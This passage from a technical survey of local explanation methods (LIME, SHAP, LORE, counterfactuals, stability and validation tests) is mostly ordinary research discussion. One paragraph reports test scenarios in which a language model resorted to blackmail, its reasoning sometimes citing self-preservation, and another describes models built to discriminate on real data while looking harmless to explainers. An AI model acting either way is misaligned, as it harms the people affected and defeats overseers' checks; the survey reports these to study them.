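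Their example in favour of conditional sampling is a search for genes that affect drug response. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit across each group. Marginal values also improved when the team replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a model that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours. A researcher studying genes can choose a different model, but someone explaining a bank's decision has to explain the bank's model.

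*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly recommends marginal sampling for debugging and conditional sampling for measuring which features are informative. The two are equivalent only if the features are independent. Many users may never deliberately choose between them because, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP use marginal sampling by default.

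A third option is to ask what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that, for linear models with two features, the answer depends on why the features are correlated. If a common cause such as working hours drives both income and deposits, changing one does not affect the other, and the causal values equal the marginal ones. If income and deposits each influence the other, the causal values equal the conditional ones. If income drives deposits but not the reverse, deposits get a score of zero when the model uses only income, but income still gets credit for raising deposits when the model uses only deposits. The method therefore requires knowledge of cause and effect that a table of records may not provide.

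More realistic inputs do not necessarily make an explanation more useful to its reader. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of filling in missing features in a study with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases. No version reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions, though conditional sampling raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. Participants found explanations clearest when the program drew every missing feature separately, ignoring all correlations. They were judging the cases rather than predicting the model's output, so the study doesn't show which version describes the model best.

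### Deleting words and rewriting them

Words in a text depend on each other even more than the fields of a loan application do. Deleting words at random from "The movie was bad" can leave "movie bad", which few reviewers would write. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal argued that if a model has never seen texts with words missing, its outputs for them depend partly on accidents such as its random initial weights. An explanation based on those outputs would mislead a reader who expects it to reflect what the model learned from its data. They proposed including texts with missing words in the training data, much as Jain's team later did with pictures. They also compared five ways of removing words and found that some produced texts much less like the training data than others.

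A language model can fill the gaps instead. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) chooses a set of words to replace, keeps the rest unchanged, and asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a fluent sentence. It generates 20 sentences for each explanation, asking the model to preserve the classifier's label in half of them and to push the text towards a different label in the other half. It then queries the classifier and fits a linear formula, as LIME does. Keeping the remaining words fixed matters because a free paraphrase changes vocabulary, grammar and tone together, so the formula can't show which change affected the output.

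The explanations cover 50 correct predictions on each of three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews, detecting hateful or offensive posts, and detecting ungrammatical sentences. The score is roughly the chance that an explanation ranks a word people marked as important above one they didn't mark, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. LLiMe uses free paraphrases written by a language model. Integrated Gradients needs access to the classifier's internals.

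| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME did worst on grammar, where deleting a word from an ungrammatical sentence usually leaves another ungrammatical sentence, so the output hardly changes. With free paraphrasing, LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hateful and offensive posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the text.

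Mihaila and colleagues call this score fidelity, but it measures agreement with people, not with the classifier. If the classifier relied on the wrong words, a correct explanation would score badly. Using only correct predictions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a classifier can be right for a bad reason. LIME-LLM also targets words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, which may account for part of its agreement with people. The results also depend on the language model. With GPT-4.1 instead of Claude, the score on film reviews fell to 0.578, which is still better than LIME but worse than Integrated Gradients.

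A fluent replacement also brings its own meaning. If "terrible" becomes "wonderful" and the classifier changes its label, the change could come from removing "terrible" or from adding "wonderful". A neutral replacement would help separate the two effects, but it is hard to find one that leaves a natural sentence.

### Resampling steps of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To find out which sentences affected the answer, a researcher can delete or rewrite one and let the model finish from there. But the model is then continuing from text it might never have written.

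In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues let the model write the alternatives. They stopped its reasoning just before a sentence and had it continue from there 100 times. They compared the final answers when the model wrote the original sentence with those when it wrote one with a different meaning. If 80% of the continuations with the original sentence reached a certain answer, but only 30% of those with a different sentence did, the sentence made a large difference. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work tended to matter most.

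*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) directly compared edits from outside with alternatives that the model had generated. In decision-making tasks, the outside edits had small and unstable effects by comparison. The team also studied test scenarios in which a model resorted to blackmail. The model's reasoning sometimes mentioned self-preservation, which a reader might take as its motive, but resampling those sentences had little effect on whether it blackmailed anyone.

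Removing a step once may not be enough, because the model can write the same idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stopped reappearing. Important planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them completely had a large effect. Replacing them only once would have understated their importance, just as hiding one copy of a repeated fact understates the importance of that fact.

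Resampling keeps the text close to what the model would normally write, but it takes a lot of computation. Generating 100 continuations for each sentence in a 100-sentence chain of reasoning means generating 10,000 in total. The user must also be able to restart the model from the middle of its reasoning. If the model almost always writes the same sentence at some point, even 100 attempts may produce hardly any alternatives to compare it with.

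### Counterfactuals without support in the data

A search for the nearest change of decision is particularly likely to end at a strange input, because it accepts any input with a different decision. De Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P²CE*, checked counterfactuals with an isolation forest, a program that flags records that are unusually easy to separate from the rest. They set it to flag about 5% of real records. It flagged between 20% and 93% of the counterfactuals from the search program DiCE, depending on the dataset and model. One of these counterfactuals raised a person's working week from 30 hours to 97.

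Their own method rejects unusual inputs during the search, which reduced the share of unusual counterfactuals to between 1% and 11% in the same tests. The suggested changes can be larger as a result. For a logistic regression on the adult dataset, adding the filter raised the average distance from 0.138 to 0.171 and reduced the share of unusual counterfactuals from 16% to 2%. The team checked the results with a test closely related to the filter, so a different test of plausibility might show a smaller improvement.

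Even a plausible counterfactual can depend on an accident of training. Suppose a bank's model approves people who earn more than 1,500, but has also learned to approve 22-year-olds who earn between 805 and 815, although no successful applicant in the training data was in this group. The clerk, who is 22 and earns 800, is told that earning 810 would be enough. The current model would approve that application, but if the bank retrains it next month, the exception could disappear. The isolation forest would probably not flag the suggestion, because a 22-year-old who earns 810 is not unusual.

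Laugel, Lesot and colleagues called such examples unjustified in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019). A counterfactual is justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without the model's decision changing along the way. In practice, a program checks this by filling the area with generated points and looking for a chain of close neighbours that all receive the same decision. In the clerk's case, every path from 810 to the approved applicants above 1,500 crosses a region where the model refuses people, so the counterfactual is unjustified. The team found a high risk of unjustified counterfactuals on several datasets, and most of the search methods they examined did not distinguish them from justified ones.

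In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) measured how close a change of decision lies to real examples. They used pretrained networks to turn pictures and texts into codes, and trained a linear classifier on the codes. From each code, they searched towards the second most likely class until the decision changed or the search reached a limit. They called a change supported if it ended near training examples of the new class. This differs from Laugel's test because a point near such examples can still lie in a separate pocket, and a distant point can still be connected to them.

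Two classifiers for handwritten digits, built on different networks, differed by about one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in the share of decisions the search changed. Both searches had the same distance limit, so part of this gap may arise because the two networks spread their codes over different distances. A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the codes fixed and retraining only the classifier from new random weights. For film reviews encoded by the language model BERT, accuracy stayed the same to the nearest percentage point, while the share of changed decisions varied by 33 points between runs.

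Distance to the boundary predicted much of the variation in whether a search succeeded, and adding the distance to examples of the new class improved the predictions. Whether a nearby counterfactual exists can therefore depend on details of training that don't show up in the model's accuracy. Gemou and colleagues searched among codes instead of pictures or texts, so a supported change to a code doesn't guarantee that a realistic picture or text would produce the changed code. Their search also requires more than the ability to query the model.

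### Estimating which values occur together

Conditional sampling is the most direct way to keep generated inputs realistic, but it requires knowing how the missing features are distributed given the known ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this distribution is usually unknown and must be approximated. With 20 features, there are about a million sets of known features, each with its own distribution of the missing ones. Looking up matching records soon fails, because even a large dataset may contain nobody with the clerk's exact age, income, job and savings.

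Existing approximations assume that the data follow bell curves, give more weight to similar records, or train a generative model. The 2026 paper uses tabular foundation models, which have learned general patterns from many tables and can predict the missing values in a new one. A good approximation reduces the number of impossible inputs, but a feature that the model ignores can still receive credit, because this would happen even if the distribution were known perfectly.

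### Constraints from experts

An expert can rule out impossible combinations directly. *Integrating Human Knowledge for Explainable AI* (Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, 2025) added such constraints to LORE for two models. One model identified what a fishing vessel was doing from features such as its speed and distance from port. The constraints required the vessel's minimum, lower-quartile, median and upper-quartile speeds to be in ascending order. The other model predicted COVID-19 levels in Spanish provinces from the preceding weeks. Its constraints required week-to-week changes to follow patterns in past data, which made a sudden jump from the lowest level to the highest unlikely.

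The team also asked language models to write generators that followed an expert's description. The table shows the statistical distance of each set of neighbours from the training data (lower means more similar) and the number of leaves in the resulting surrogate tree for one example from each task.

| Generator | Distance, vessels | Distance, COVID-19 | Leaves, vessels | Leaves, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
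| Random | 111.9 | 0.38 | 153 | 136 |
| LORE's genetic search | 12.9 | 3.22 | 39 | 36 |
| Expert constraints | 13.6 | 1.75 | 3 | 2 |
| Genetic search with constraints | 15.0 | 4.34 | 6 | 3 |
| Written by a language model | 8.1 | 2.02 | 5 | 5 |

Cappuccio and colleagues conclude that the generators with expert knowledge matched the training data better, but their figures are less clear. On the COVID-19 data, random generation gave the closest match, and on the vessel data, LORE's ordinary search was slightly closer than the version with constraints. This is partly because the measure compares each neighbourhood with the whole training set, so a generator that stays close to one vessel scores badly even if all its neighbours are realistic. Counting how many neighbours break a known rule would be a more direct test.

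The constraints produced much smaller trees, but the team often found the rules from all the generators unconvincing. Under one rule, the predicted level was, in effect, the third of four if the level two weeks earlier was not the third and the level six weeks earlier was not the fourth. The team describes realistic neighbours as "necessary but insufficient" for explanations that match human reasoning. The experiments support the claim that realistic neighbours are insufficient, but don't show that they are necessary.

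The vessel generator also introduced a bias by more often changing features that a decision tree had found useful for recognising each activity in the training data. Features that rarely change in the neighbourhood are unlikely to enter the surrogate tree, even if the black box uses them. The explanation may then agree with experts because their view of the important features shaped the sample. Constraints that only forbid impossible combinations are less likely to cause this problem than constraints that determine which features vary.

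### Borrowing real records

Generative models can learn how features vary together without an expert, but they also introduce errors. ABELE's decoder, for example, loses or adds details. Another option is to use only real records, but in a small dataset the nearest ones may be far from the instance.

In *ITL-LIME*, Raza, Wang and colleagues (2025) supplement a small dataset with records from a larger one that has the same features and labels. They divide the larger dataset into clusters and choose one record from each to represent it. To explain a decision about an instance, they find the closest representative with the same label and take the records in its cluster. They add the instance's nearest neighbours from the small dataset and query the black box about all these records. They then explain the decision with a linear formula fitted to the answers, giving more weight to records that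 a neural network places close to the instance.

In one test, the models predicted diabetes for 763 patients in the Virgin Islands and 523 in Guam, and the borrowed records came from 96,738 patients on the US mainland. The team explained 40 predictions for each model. For a support vector machine in the Virgin Islands, the F1 score for the surrogate's agreement with the model was 0.692 with ITL-LIME and 0.606 with LIME. D-LIME, which uses real records but borrows none, scored 0.661, so it achieved more than half of ITL-LIME's improvement over LIME without the mainland patients. Repeated runs of both ITL-LIME and D-LIME always selected the same three most important features, so that consistency did not require borrowed records.

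The borrowed patients are real, so their combinations of features are possible, but they can still be out-of-distribution for the model. Raza and colleagues designed the method for datasets whose distributions differ, and the Guam model learned only from patients in Guam. If a type of patient is common on the mainland but almost absent from Guam, the model's predictions for that type may be as arbitrary as its predictions for an invented patient.

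## Why the same decision gets different explanations

Suppose the refused clerk asks for an explanation on Monday and again on Tuesday. The bank has not changed its model, but Monday's explanation is about age and Tuesday's is about income. Most of the methods described so far can produce such differences because they draw their neighbours at random. Explanations can also differ between two almost identical applicants, or between two analysts who set up the same program differently. Each kind of instability has different causes and is measured differently.

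| Kind of instability | What differs between the two explanations | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Only the random draw | Jaccard overlap of the features used |
| Input | The instance, very slightly | Local Lipschitz ratio |
| Setting | The neighbourhood, kernel width or surrogate | Agreement between the feature rankings |

### Reruns on one input

The Jaccard overlap of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number that appear in either. If Monday's rule uses age and income and Tuesday's uses income and job, the overlap is 1/3.

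Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one record from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 samples per run and five features per explanation. LIME selected only three features consistently, and even their order varied. Zhou and colleagues blame this variation on the random sampling, made worse by the lasso's tendency to pick up irrelevant features.

Features can swap places even if nothing is wrong with the black box or the surrogate. Suppose that with unlimited samples LIME's coefficients would settle at 0.10 for income and 0.09 for age, and that in a single run each has an independent standard error of 0.02. The difference between them averages 0.01, with a standard error of

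√(0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.028.

Age ranks higher whenever the difference is below zero. Zero is only 0.35 standard errors below the average difference, so this happens in about 36% of runs, and two runs disagree about the order 46% of the time.

To cut the 36% to 5%, the average difference must be 1.645 standard errors above zero, so the standard error has to shrink by a factor of 4.65. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so this takes about 22 (4.65²) times as many samples. LIME's default of 5,000 would become about 108,000. If the two coefficients were exactly equal, no number of samples would reliably rank one above the other.

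Mathematicians have proved that LIME's explanation stabilizes with enough samples, but their results are little help in choosing how many to use. In *What does LIME really see in images?*, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels. For 20 superpixels, that power is 1.28 billion, before the other factors are included. Tan and colleagues proved a guarantee for LIME with ridge regression in which the required number of samples grows exponentially. Both numbers cover the worst case, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

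A high Jaccard overlap can hide a lot of variation. Zhou and colleagues also explained a formula with five inputs, two of which had slopes of 5.2 and 5. Over 20 runs of LIME, the top four features had an average overlap of 0.79. The top three were the same every time, so only fourth place varied. An average of 0.79 means that one feature came fourth in nine or ten runs and the other in the rest, a nearly even split.

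Guidotti and colleagues used the same measure to compare LORE with Anchors. They explained each instance ten times and averaged the overlap of the features in the rules. The table gives the results for two of their three types of black box.

| Dataset | Black box | LORE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| german credit | Neural network | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| german credit | Support vector machine | 0.82 | 0.32 |
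| compas | Neural network | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| compas | Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| adult | Neural network | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| adult | Support vector machine | 0.87 | 0.67 |

LORE was ahead every time, but on compas the gaps were much smaller than the standard deviations (0.13 to 0.20). The measure also ignores thresholds, so "income at most 900" and "income at most 1,500" count as the same feature. LORE chooses new thresholds in every run while Anchors takes them from fixed bins, so the comparison leaves out a source of variation that affects only LORE.

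### How trees magnify small differences

LORE's rules vary partly because it builds its trees greedily. The algorithm chooses the split that looks best at each step and never reconsiders it, so a tiny difference between two samples can produce a different rule.

Suppose LORE generates 500 approved neighbours and 500 refused ones for the bank that refuses anyone who is 25 or under or earns at most 900. Of the refused neighbours, 199 meet both conditions, 151 meet only the age condition and 150 meet only the income condition. Splitting on age leaves 150 refusals mixed in with the approvals, for an average Gini index of 0.231. Splitting on income leaves 151, for an index of 0.232. CART tests age first because its index is lower. If the next run generates 150 neighbours who meet only the age condition and 151 who meet only the income condition, the two indices swap and CART tests income first.

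The clerk's rule then changes from "25 or under → refuse" to "income at most 900 → refuse". The two rules have a Jaccard overlap of zero, although the samples differ by one neighbour in 1,000 and the two trees classify every possible applicant the same way. Both rules are correct, and the counterfactual rule is the same in both runs.

Such a swap is likely if the two groups are about equally common. With about 300 neighbours divided between them at random, the difference in their sizes typically varies by about √300, or 17, from run to run. Replacing one neighbour would barely change a linear formula. In a deeper tree, a new first split also changes which neighbours reach each later split, so the differences spread down the tree.

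### Near-identical inputs

An applicant who earns 801 would expect much the same explanation as one who earns 800. The local Lipschitz ratio measures how badly a method can fail this expectation. It divides the distance between two inputs' lists of scores by the distance between the inputs themselves, and takes the largest value that a search finds near x. ABELE's maps were steadier than LIME's on this measure.

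Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, made the first systematic measurements of this kind. They tested LIME, occlusion, several gradient-based methods, and SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values. On a toy problem with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. The researchers also added faint noise to a handwritten digit classified by a neural network. The network's confidence barely changed, but the explanations did, sometimes dramatically for LIME and occlusion. Overall, methods that perturb the input were less stable than those that use gradients.

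For a method with random sampling, however, the ratio also reflects rerun instability. A coefficient with a standard error of 0.02 typically differs by about 0.028 between two runs. If the two inputs are 0.001 apart, that difference alone gives a ratio of 28, even if both explanations would converge to the same values with more samples. Searching for the largest ratio makes this worse, because it tends to select pairs whose explanations differ by chance. Using the same random draws for both inputs would remove much of this noise.

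*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives an upper limit on the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input for C-LIME, a variant of LIME. The limit is the model's steepest slope divided by twice the standard deviation of the perturbations. It doesn't depend on the number of features, but halving the standard deviation doubles it. Narrowing the neighbourhood therefore makes the explanation more local, but weakens the guarantee that nearby inputs get similar explanations.

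### Different settings

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings of features agree. It is the number of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed ones score −1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

As described earlier, changing only LIME's kernel width reversed the sign of about a fifth of the coefficients on German credit records. *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria* (Pawar, Beder and colleagues, 2024) varied the neighbourhood instead, using three medical datasets and a linear classifier. Each neighbourhood contained only inputs with the same decision as the patient, only inputs with the other decision, or a mixture. The paper compared each resulting feature ranking with a reference ranking by sufficiency.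 A feature is highly sufficient if copying the patient's value for it into the records of people with the other decision usually switches their decision to the patient's.

On the heart disease data, SHAP's rankings had an average tau of 0.21 when it used same-decision neighbours and 0.62 when it used other-decision neighbours, so they put about 60% and 81% of feature pairs in the same order as the reference. If the reference was the same in both cases, the two sets of rankings must have disagreed with each other on at least a fifth of the pairs on average. The higher score doesn't make other-decision neighbours the right choice in general, because the definition of sufficiency itself uses people with the other decision.

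Settings also affect how much reruns differ. In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene explained the decisions of programs that detect network attacks, using 30 runs for each combination of surrogate and noise. With a tree as the surrogate, the overlap of the top ten features across runs was 0.71 for one detector with bell-curve noise and 0.99 for another with noise from a Pareto distribution, which has occasional very large values. The study covers only three network records. Choosing a type of noise for its stable results also changes which inputs the explanation describes.

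### What the remedies cost

S-LIME keeps adding samples until the ranking is stable. Each time the lasso is about to add a feature, the program compares the two leading candidates and estimates the probability that the same one would lead in a fresh sample. If that probability is too low, it calculates how many samples it needs and starts again. For the coefficients of 0.10 and 0.09, a test of this form would require about 43 times as many samples, rather than 22 times, because it compares one noisy run with another instead of with the true order.

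Zhou and colleagues capped the number of samples at 10,000 for the breast cancer data. At the cap, the program returns its ranking without testing it. The top four features were the same in all 20 runs, but the average overlap for the top five was 0.85, which means six runs chose a different fifth feature from the other 14. They also explained a network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, which gives LIME 600 features to choose from. With S-LIME, which could use up to 100,000 samples, the overlap of the top five rose from LIME's 0.26 to 1.0 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for another. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear formula with a few features may not suit such a network at all, and more samples can't fix that.

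DLIME removes the random draw. It sorts the training records into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the instance and fits a linear formula to the records in it. In *DLIME* (2019), ten repeated explanations were identical, while LIME's differed. This is weak evidence of quality, since any program gives identical results if its random number generator always starts from the same point. DLIME also needs the training data, and an unusual applicant may have few records nearby.

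BayesLIME reports the noise rather than reducing it, by attaching an interval to each coefficient. With intervals of about two standard errors either side, the coefficient for income would run from 0.06 to 0.14 and the one for age from 0.05 to 0.13. The clerk could see, without the program drawing 22 times as many samples, that the run gives no good reason to rank one above the other. Zhou and colleagues note that a Bayesian method requires a prior, an assumption about the coefficients made before seeing any samples. The intervals also cover only the uncertainty within one choice of neighbourhood and kernel width. BayLIME, a different method, uses prior knowledge to make the coefficients themselves more stable.

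Averages vary less than single results, so LORE_sa, the 2022 version of LORE, generates five neighbourhoods, fits a tree to each and merges the five trees into one that makes the same decisions as the five together. It then removes any test whose branches all lead to the same decision. In its designers' experiments, explanations varied less than LORE's, both between reruns and between similar records, and fidelity was about the same. The rules also covered more neighbours but were somewhat less precise.

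An explanation took about 316 seconds on average. A variant that fitted one final tree to all five neighbourhoods, instead of merging trees, still took about 285 seconds, so most of the time went into steps other than merging. Merging can't remove every arbitrary choice. At the bank where either condition is enough, all five trees make the same decisions, but the merged tree must still test either age or income first.

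A more recent approach makes the tree's thresholds gradual. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit an ordinary tree to LIME's neighbourhood and convert it into a small neural network. A condition such as "25 or under" becomes a smooth curve, so the surrogate's output no longer changes abruptly between ages 25 and 26. Further training adjusts all the thresholds together instead of one at a time.

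They compared the result with other versions of LIME on eight datasets, using a neural network as the black box. The table shows the scores for a dataset of Californian house prices. The two similarity columns show how close the lists of feature scores are in direction, where 1 means identical. Fidelity is R².

| Method | Similarity between reruns | Similarity to the two nearest records' explanations | Fidelity |
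|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, linear formula | 0.999 | 0.834 | 0.297 |
| LIME, ordinary tree | 0.999 | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| DLIME | 1.000 | 0.756 | 0.260 |
| GLIME | 0.999 | 0.869 | 0.465 |
| LIME, neural decision tree | 0.973 | 0.794 | 0.960 |

The neural tree had higher fidelity than LIME's linear formula on seven of the eight datasets, but lower similarity between reruns on all eight. The largest gap was on handwritten digits, where LIME scored 0.980 and the tree 0.816. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variation can increase the chance of finding a more faithful explanation. Users benefit only if they run the program several times and compare the results, because they can't tell from a single run whether its explanation is one of the more faithful ones.

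On all eight datasets, DLIME gave the same explanation each time it was rerun on the same record, but its explanations of neighbouring records differed more than LIME's. A likely reason is that two similar houses can fall into different clusters, and DLIME then explains them from entirely different records. Removing the variation between reruns can therefore make the explanations of similar inputs differ more.

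Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute the near-perfect stability of many LIME variants to the rigidity of a linear surrogate. GLIME complicates this account because it also fits a linear surrogate, yet it had higher fidelity than LIME on all eight datasets, and its similarity between reruns was always within 0.01 of LIME's. Better sampling can evidently improve fidelity without making explanations less stable.

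Explanations can change in ways a reader would notice even when scores in the rerun column are close to 1. If two coefficients of 0.10 and 0.09 swap places, the similarity is still 0.994. The two trees that gave the clerk entirely different rules would also score about 0.99 if we rate each feature by how much its splits reduce the Gini index.

### When a faithful explanation should change

Stability is only worth having in an explanation that also describes the model, since a program that gave every input the same explanation would be perfectly stable and useless. Sometimes a correct explanation has to change abruptly. For example, the model with a switch from the section on LIME adds X1 and X2 if X6 is zero or less, and X3 and X4 if it is above zero. If two inputs differ only in X6, which is −0.001 in the first and 0.001 in the second, the correct scores for X1 to X4 are (1, 1, 0, 0) for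 the first and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the second. The scores are a distance of 2 apart and the inputs are 0.002 apart, so the correct explanation has a Lipschitz ratio of at least 1,000. LIME would look far more stable because it doesn't detect the switch. For an instance like the one in that section, crossing the switch would move LIME's coefficients only from about 0.17 to 0.16 for X1 and X2, and from 0.48 to 0.52 for X3 and X4.

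Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that explanations should be stable because people use them to predict what the model will do in similar cases, and can't do that if an explanation holds only at a single point. They are mainly concerned with changes to the input that leave the model's output almost unchanged. In one example, a network gave two nearly indistinguishable photographs of a dog the same label, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their gradient maps looked very different.

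Even there, the maps may have been accurate. The function f(x) = 0.001 × sin(1000x) returns 0 at both x = 0 and x = 0.00314, but its slope is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second. A method that reports slopes must therefore give opposite answers at these points. Both answers are correct, but they don't help someone who wants to know what a larger change would do, since the output never moves more than 0.001 from zero.

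How stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider it reasonable for an explanation used in debugging to include every influence on the output, even background noise that affects one picture's result but not the next. They suggest that an explanation may need to be more stable than the model itself if its reader wants to understand the subject the model has learned about. Such an explanation deliberately leaves out behaviour that a regulator investigating an erratic model would want to see.

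These arguments don't excuse differences between reruns, because the model and the input are the same each time, but the differences can still be informative. If the explanation the clerk receives alternates between age and income, the cause may be noise, or either one may be enough for a refusal. In the second case, always using the same random draws would hide one of the reasons. Someone with query access can check by changing age alone, then income alone, and then both. If only changing both leads to an approval, the clerk should receive both reasons.

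## Testing what a local explanation establishes

A few extra queries can show whether age alone or income alone decided the clerk's case. Testing a whole surrogate is harder, because the result depends on which inputs the tester chooses. Developers often test it on the same neighbours they used to fit it, which makes the test circular.

In the earlier example, the refused neighbours all earn less than 850 and the approved ones all earn more than 1,200. CART would normally put its threshold halfway between these figures, at 1,025, and the tree would match the bank's model on every neighbour. But the bank's real threshold is 900, so the tree refuses applicants earning between 900 and 1,025 whom the bank's model approves. If last year's applicants with incomes between 700 and 1,200 are spread evenly over that range, the tree is wrong about a quarter of them.

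The LORE_sa paper measured the method's fidelity, precision and coverage on the neighbours it generated. Such scores can be too high, and LORE's rules did worse when Rasouli and Yu checked them on real records.

### Choosing different test inputs

The easiest improvement is to test the surrogate on fresh neighbours from the same generator, which shows whether it has merely memorised its sample. If coin tosses replaced the black box's answers for 1,000 neighbours, a tree that keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one decision would still match all 1,000, provided no two neighbours are identical. It would match only about half of 1,000 fresh neighbours. This test can't expose the mistake about incomes, because the generator leaves the same gap in every sample.

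Testing the explanation on real applicants whom the program has not used would expose this problem and offer some protection against deliberate deception. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack in which a model discriminates on real data but behaves harmlessly on artificial inputs like those that LIME and SHAP generate. A surrogate fitted to such inputs could agree with the model on thousands more of them without revealing the discrimination.

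Real cases close to the instance may be scarce. If the surrogate agrees with the model on 17 of 20 similar applicants, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 64% to 95%. Pooling results across thousands of applicants gives a precise average for the method, but it doesn't show whether this clerk's surrogate is a poor one. Scoring refusals and approvals separately also helps, because if the model refuses 95% of applicants like the clerk, a surrogate that always predicts a refusal agrees with it 95% of the time.

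Another test is to fit the surrogate on one sampler's neighbours and score it on another's. If its agreement with the model falls from 99% to 80%, the explanation depends heavily on the sampler, although the drop doesn't show which sampler's region matters to the clerk.

Samplers can even differ in what they treat as close. Maratea and Ferone (2021), in *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models*, point out that inputs that are close in terms a person understands may not be close in the data the model receives. LIME treats greying out one segment of a photograph as a single step, although it may change thousands of pixels. Slightly brightening the whole photograph is a small change to the model's input, but greying out segments can't show how the network responds to it, or to the sepia tone mentioned earlier.

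Maratea and Ferone also argue that validation is difficult because nobody has a true explanation to compare with. In their example, all the socks in the training data are red and all the trousers are blue. The explanation that the sea is a pair of trousers because it is blue would then seem plausible, and they see no formal way to reject it. But someone who can query the model can test whether it relies on colour by submitting a picture of red trousers. Researchers can also build models whose decision rules they already know and compare the explanations with those rules.

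### Models with known reasons

LORE_sa's designers generated 1,400 datasets with between 2 and 128 features, some of which were pure noise. They used 700 datasets to build rule-based classifiers, for which the correct explanation of an input was the rule it satisfied. They used the other 700 to build linear models, for which the correct explanation came from the slopes at the nearest part of the decision boundary. Each dataset supplied 1,000 inputs to explain. The score was

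F1 = 2pr/(p + r),

where p is the share of features in the explanation that are correct, and r is the share of correct features that the explanation includes.

LORE_sa scored highest with 16 or fewer features. With more features, it did about as well as LIME and SHAP on the rule-based models and slightly worse on the linear ones.

The score favours short explanations, because any feature with a nonzero weight counts as included. Suppose a model uses two of ten features. A linear explanation that gives large weights to those two and tiny weights to the other eight has p = 0.2 and r = 1, so it scores 0.33. A rule that names only one of the two has p = 1 and r = 0.5, so it scores 0.67.

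The score also doesn't account for thresholds, and it can penalise a concise rule. In the example from Izza and colleagues, a tree's path had four conditions, although two were enough to guarantee the answer. If the full path counts as the correct explanation, a rule with only those two scores 0.67.

Success on artificial models doesn't show how a method would handle a network trained on real data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a test that gives such a network a known reason for its decisions. For example, researchers could add a meaningless word to the positive reviews in the training data. They would then check that the trained classifier relies on the word and see whether the explanation ranks it near the top. A method that passes may still miss other kinds of fault, such as one that depends on two words together.

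Anyone who controls the model can also replace its learned weights with random ones and explain the same input again. If the explanation hardly changes, it does not reflect what the model learned. Passing this check is necessary but is weak evidence, since a useless explanation can change too. General-purpose scores are also inconclusive. Deletion and insertion scores depend on the values used to fill in removed features, and a method that ranks first on one measure of faithfulness often ranks last on another.

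### Whether an explanation narrows down the model

An explanation can agree perfectly with the model and still be uninformative, as in "The model refused you because it refused you." In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) therefore examine whether an explanation narrows down the possible models.

A person starts with a class F of models they consider possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. Learning the output for x leaves only the models in F that give that output. Learning the explanation as well leaves only those for which it would be valid. The explanation is informative if this last step makes the class less complex, not just smaller.

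Their measure, Rademacher complexity, is similar to the test with coin tosses. Draw n random inputs and toss a coin for each to give it a label σ of 1 or −1. Then find the model g in the class whose outputs, which run from −1 to 1, best match the labels. The complexity is the average quality of the best match:

R_n(F) = E[max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σ_i g(x_i)].

A class that can match every pattern of tosses has a complexity of 1, while a class with only one model has a complexity of 0 because its matches and mismatches cancel out on average.

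The table summarises the main results. A Lipschitz function is one whose output changes by at most a fixed number L times the distance its input moves.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes at x, which LIME approximates | Any differentiable function | A function whose slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP values | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
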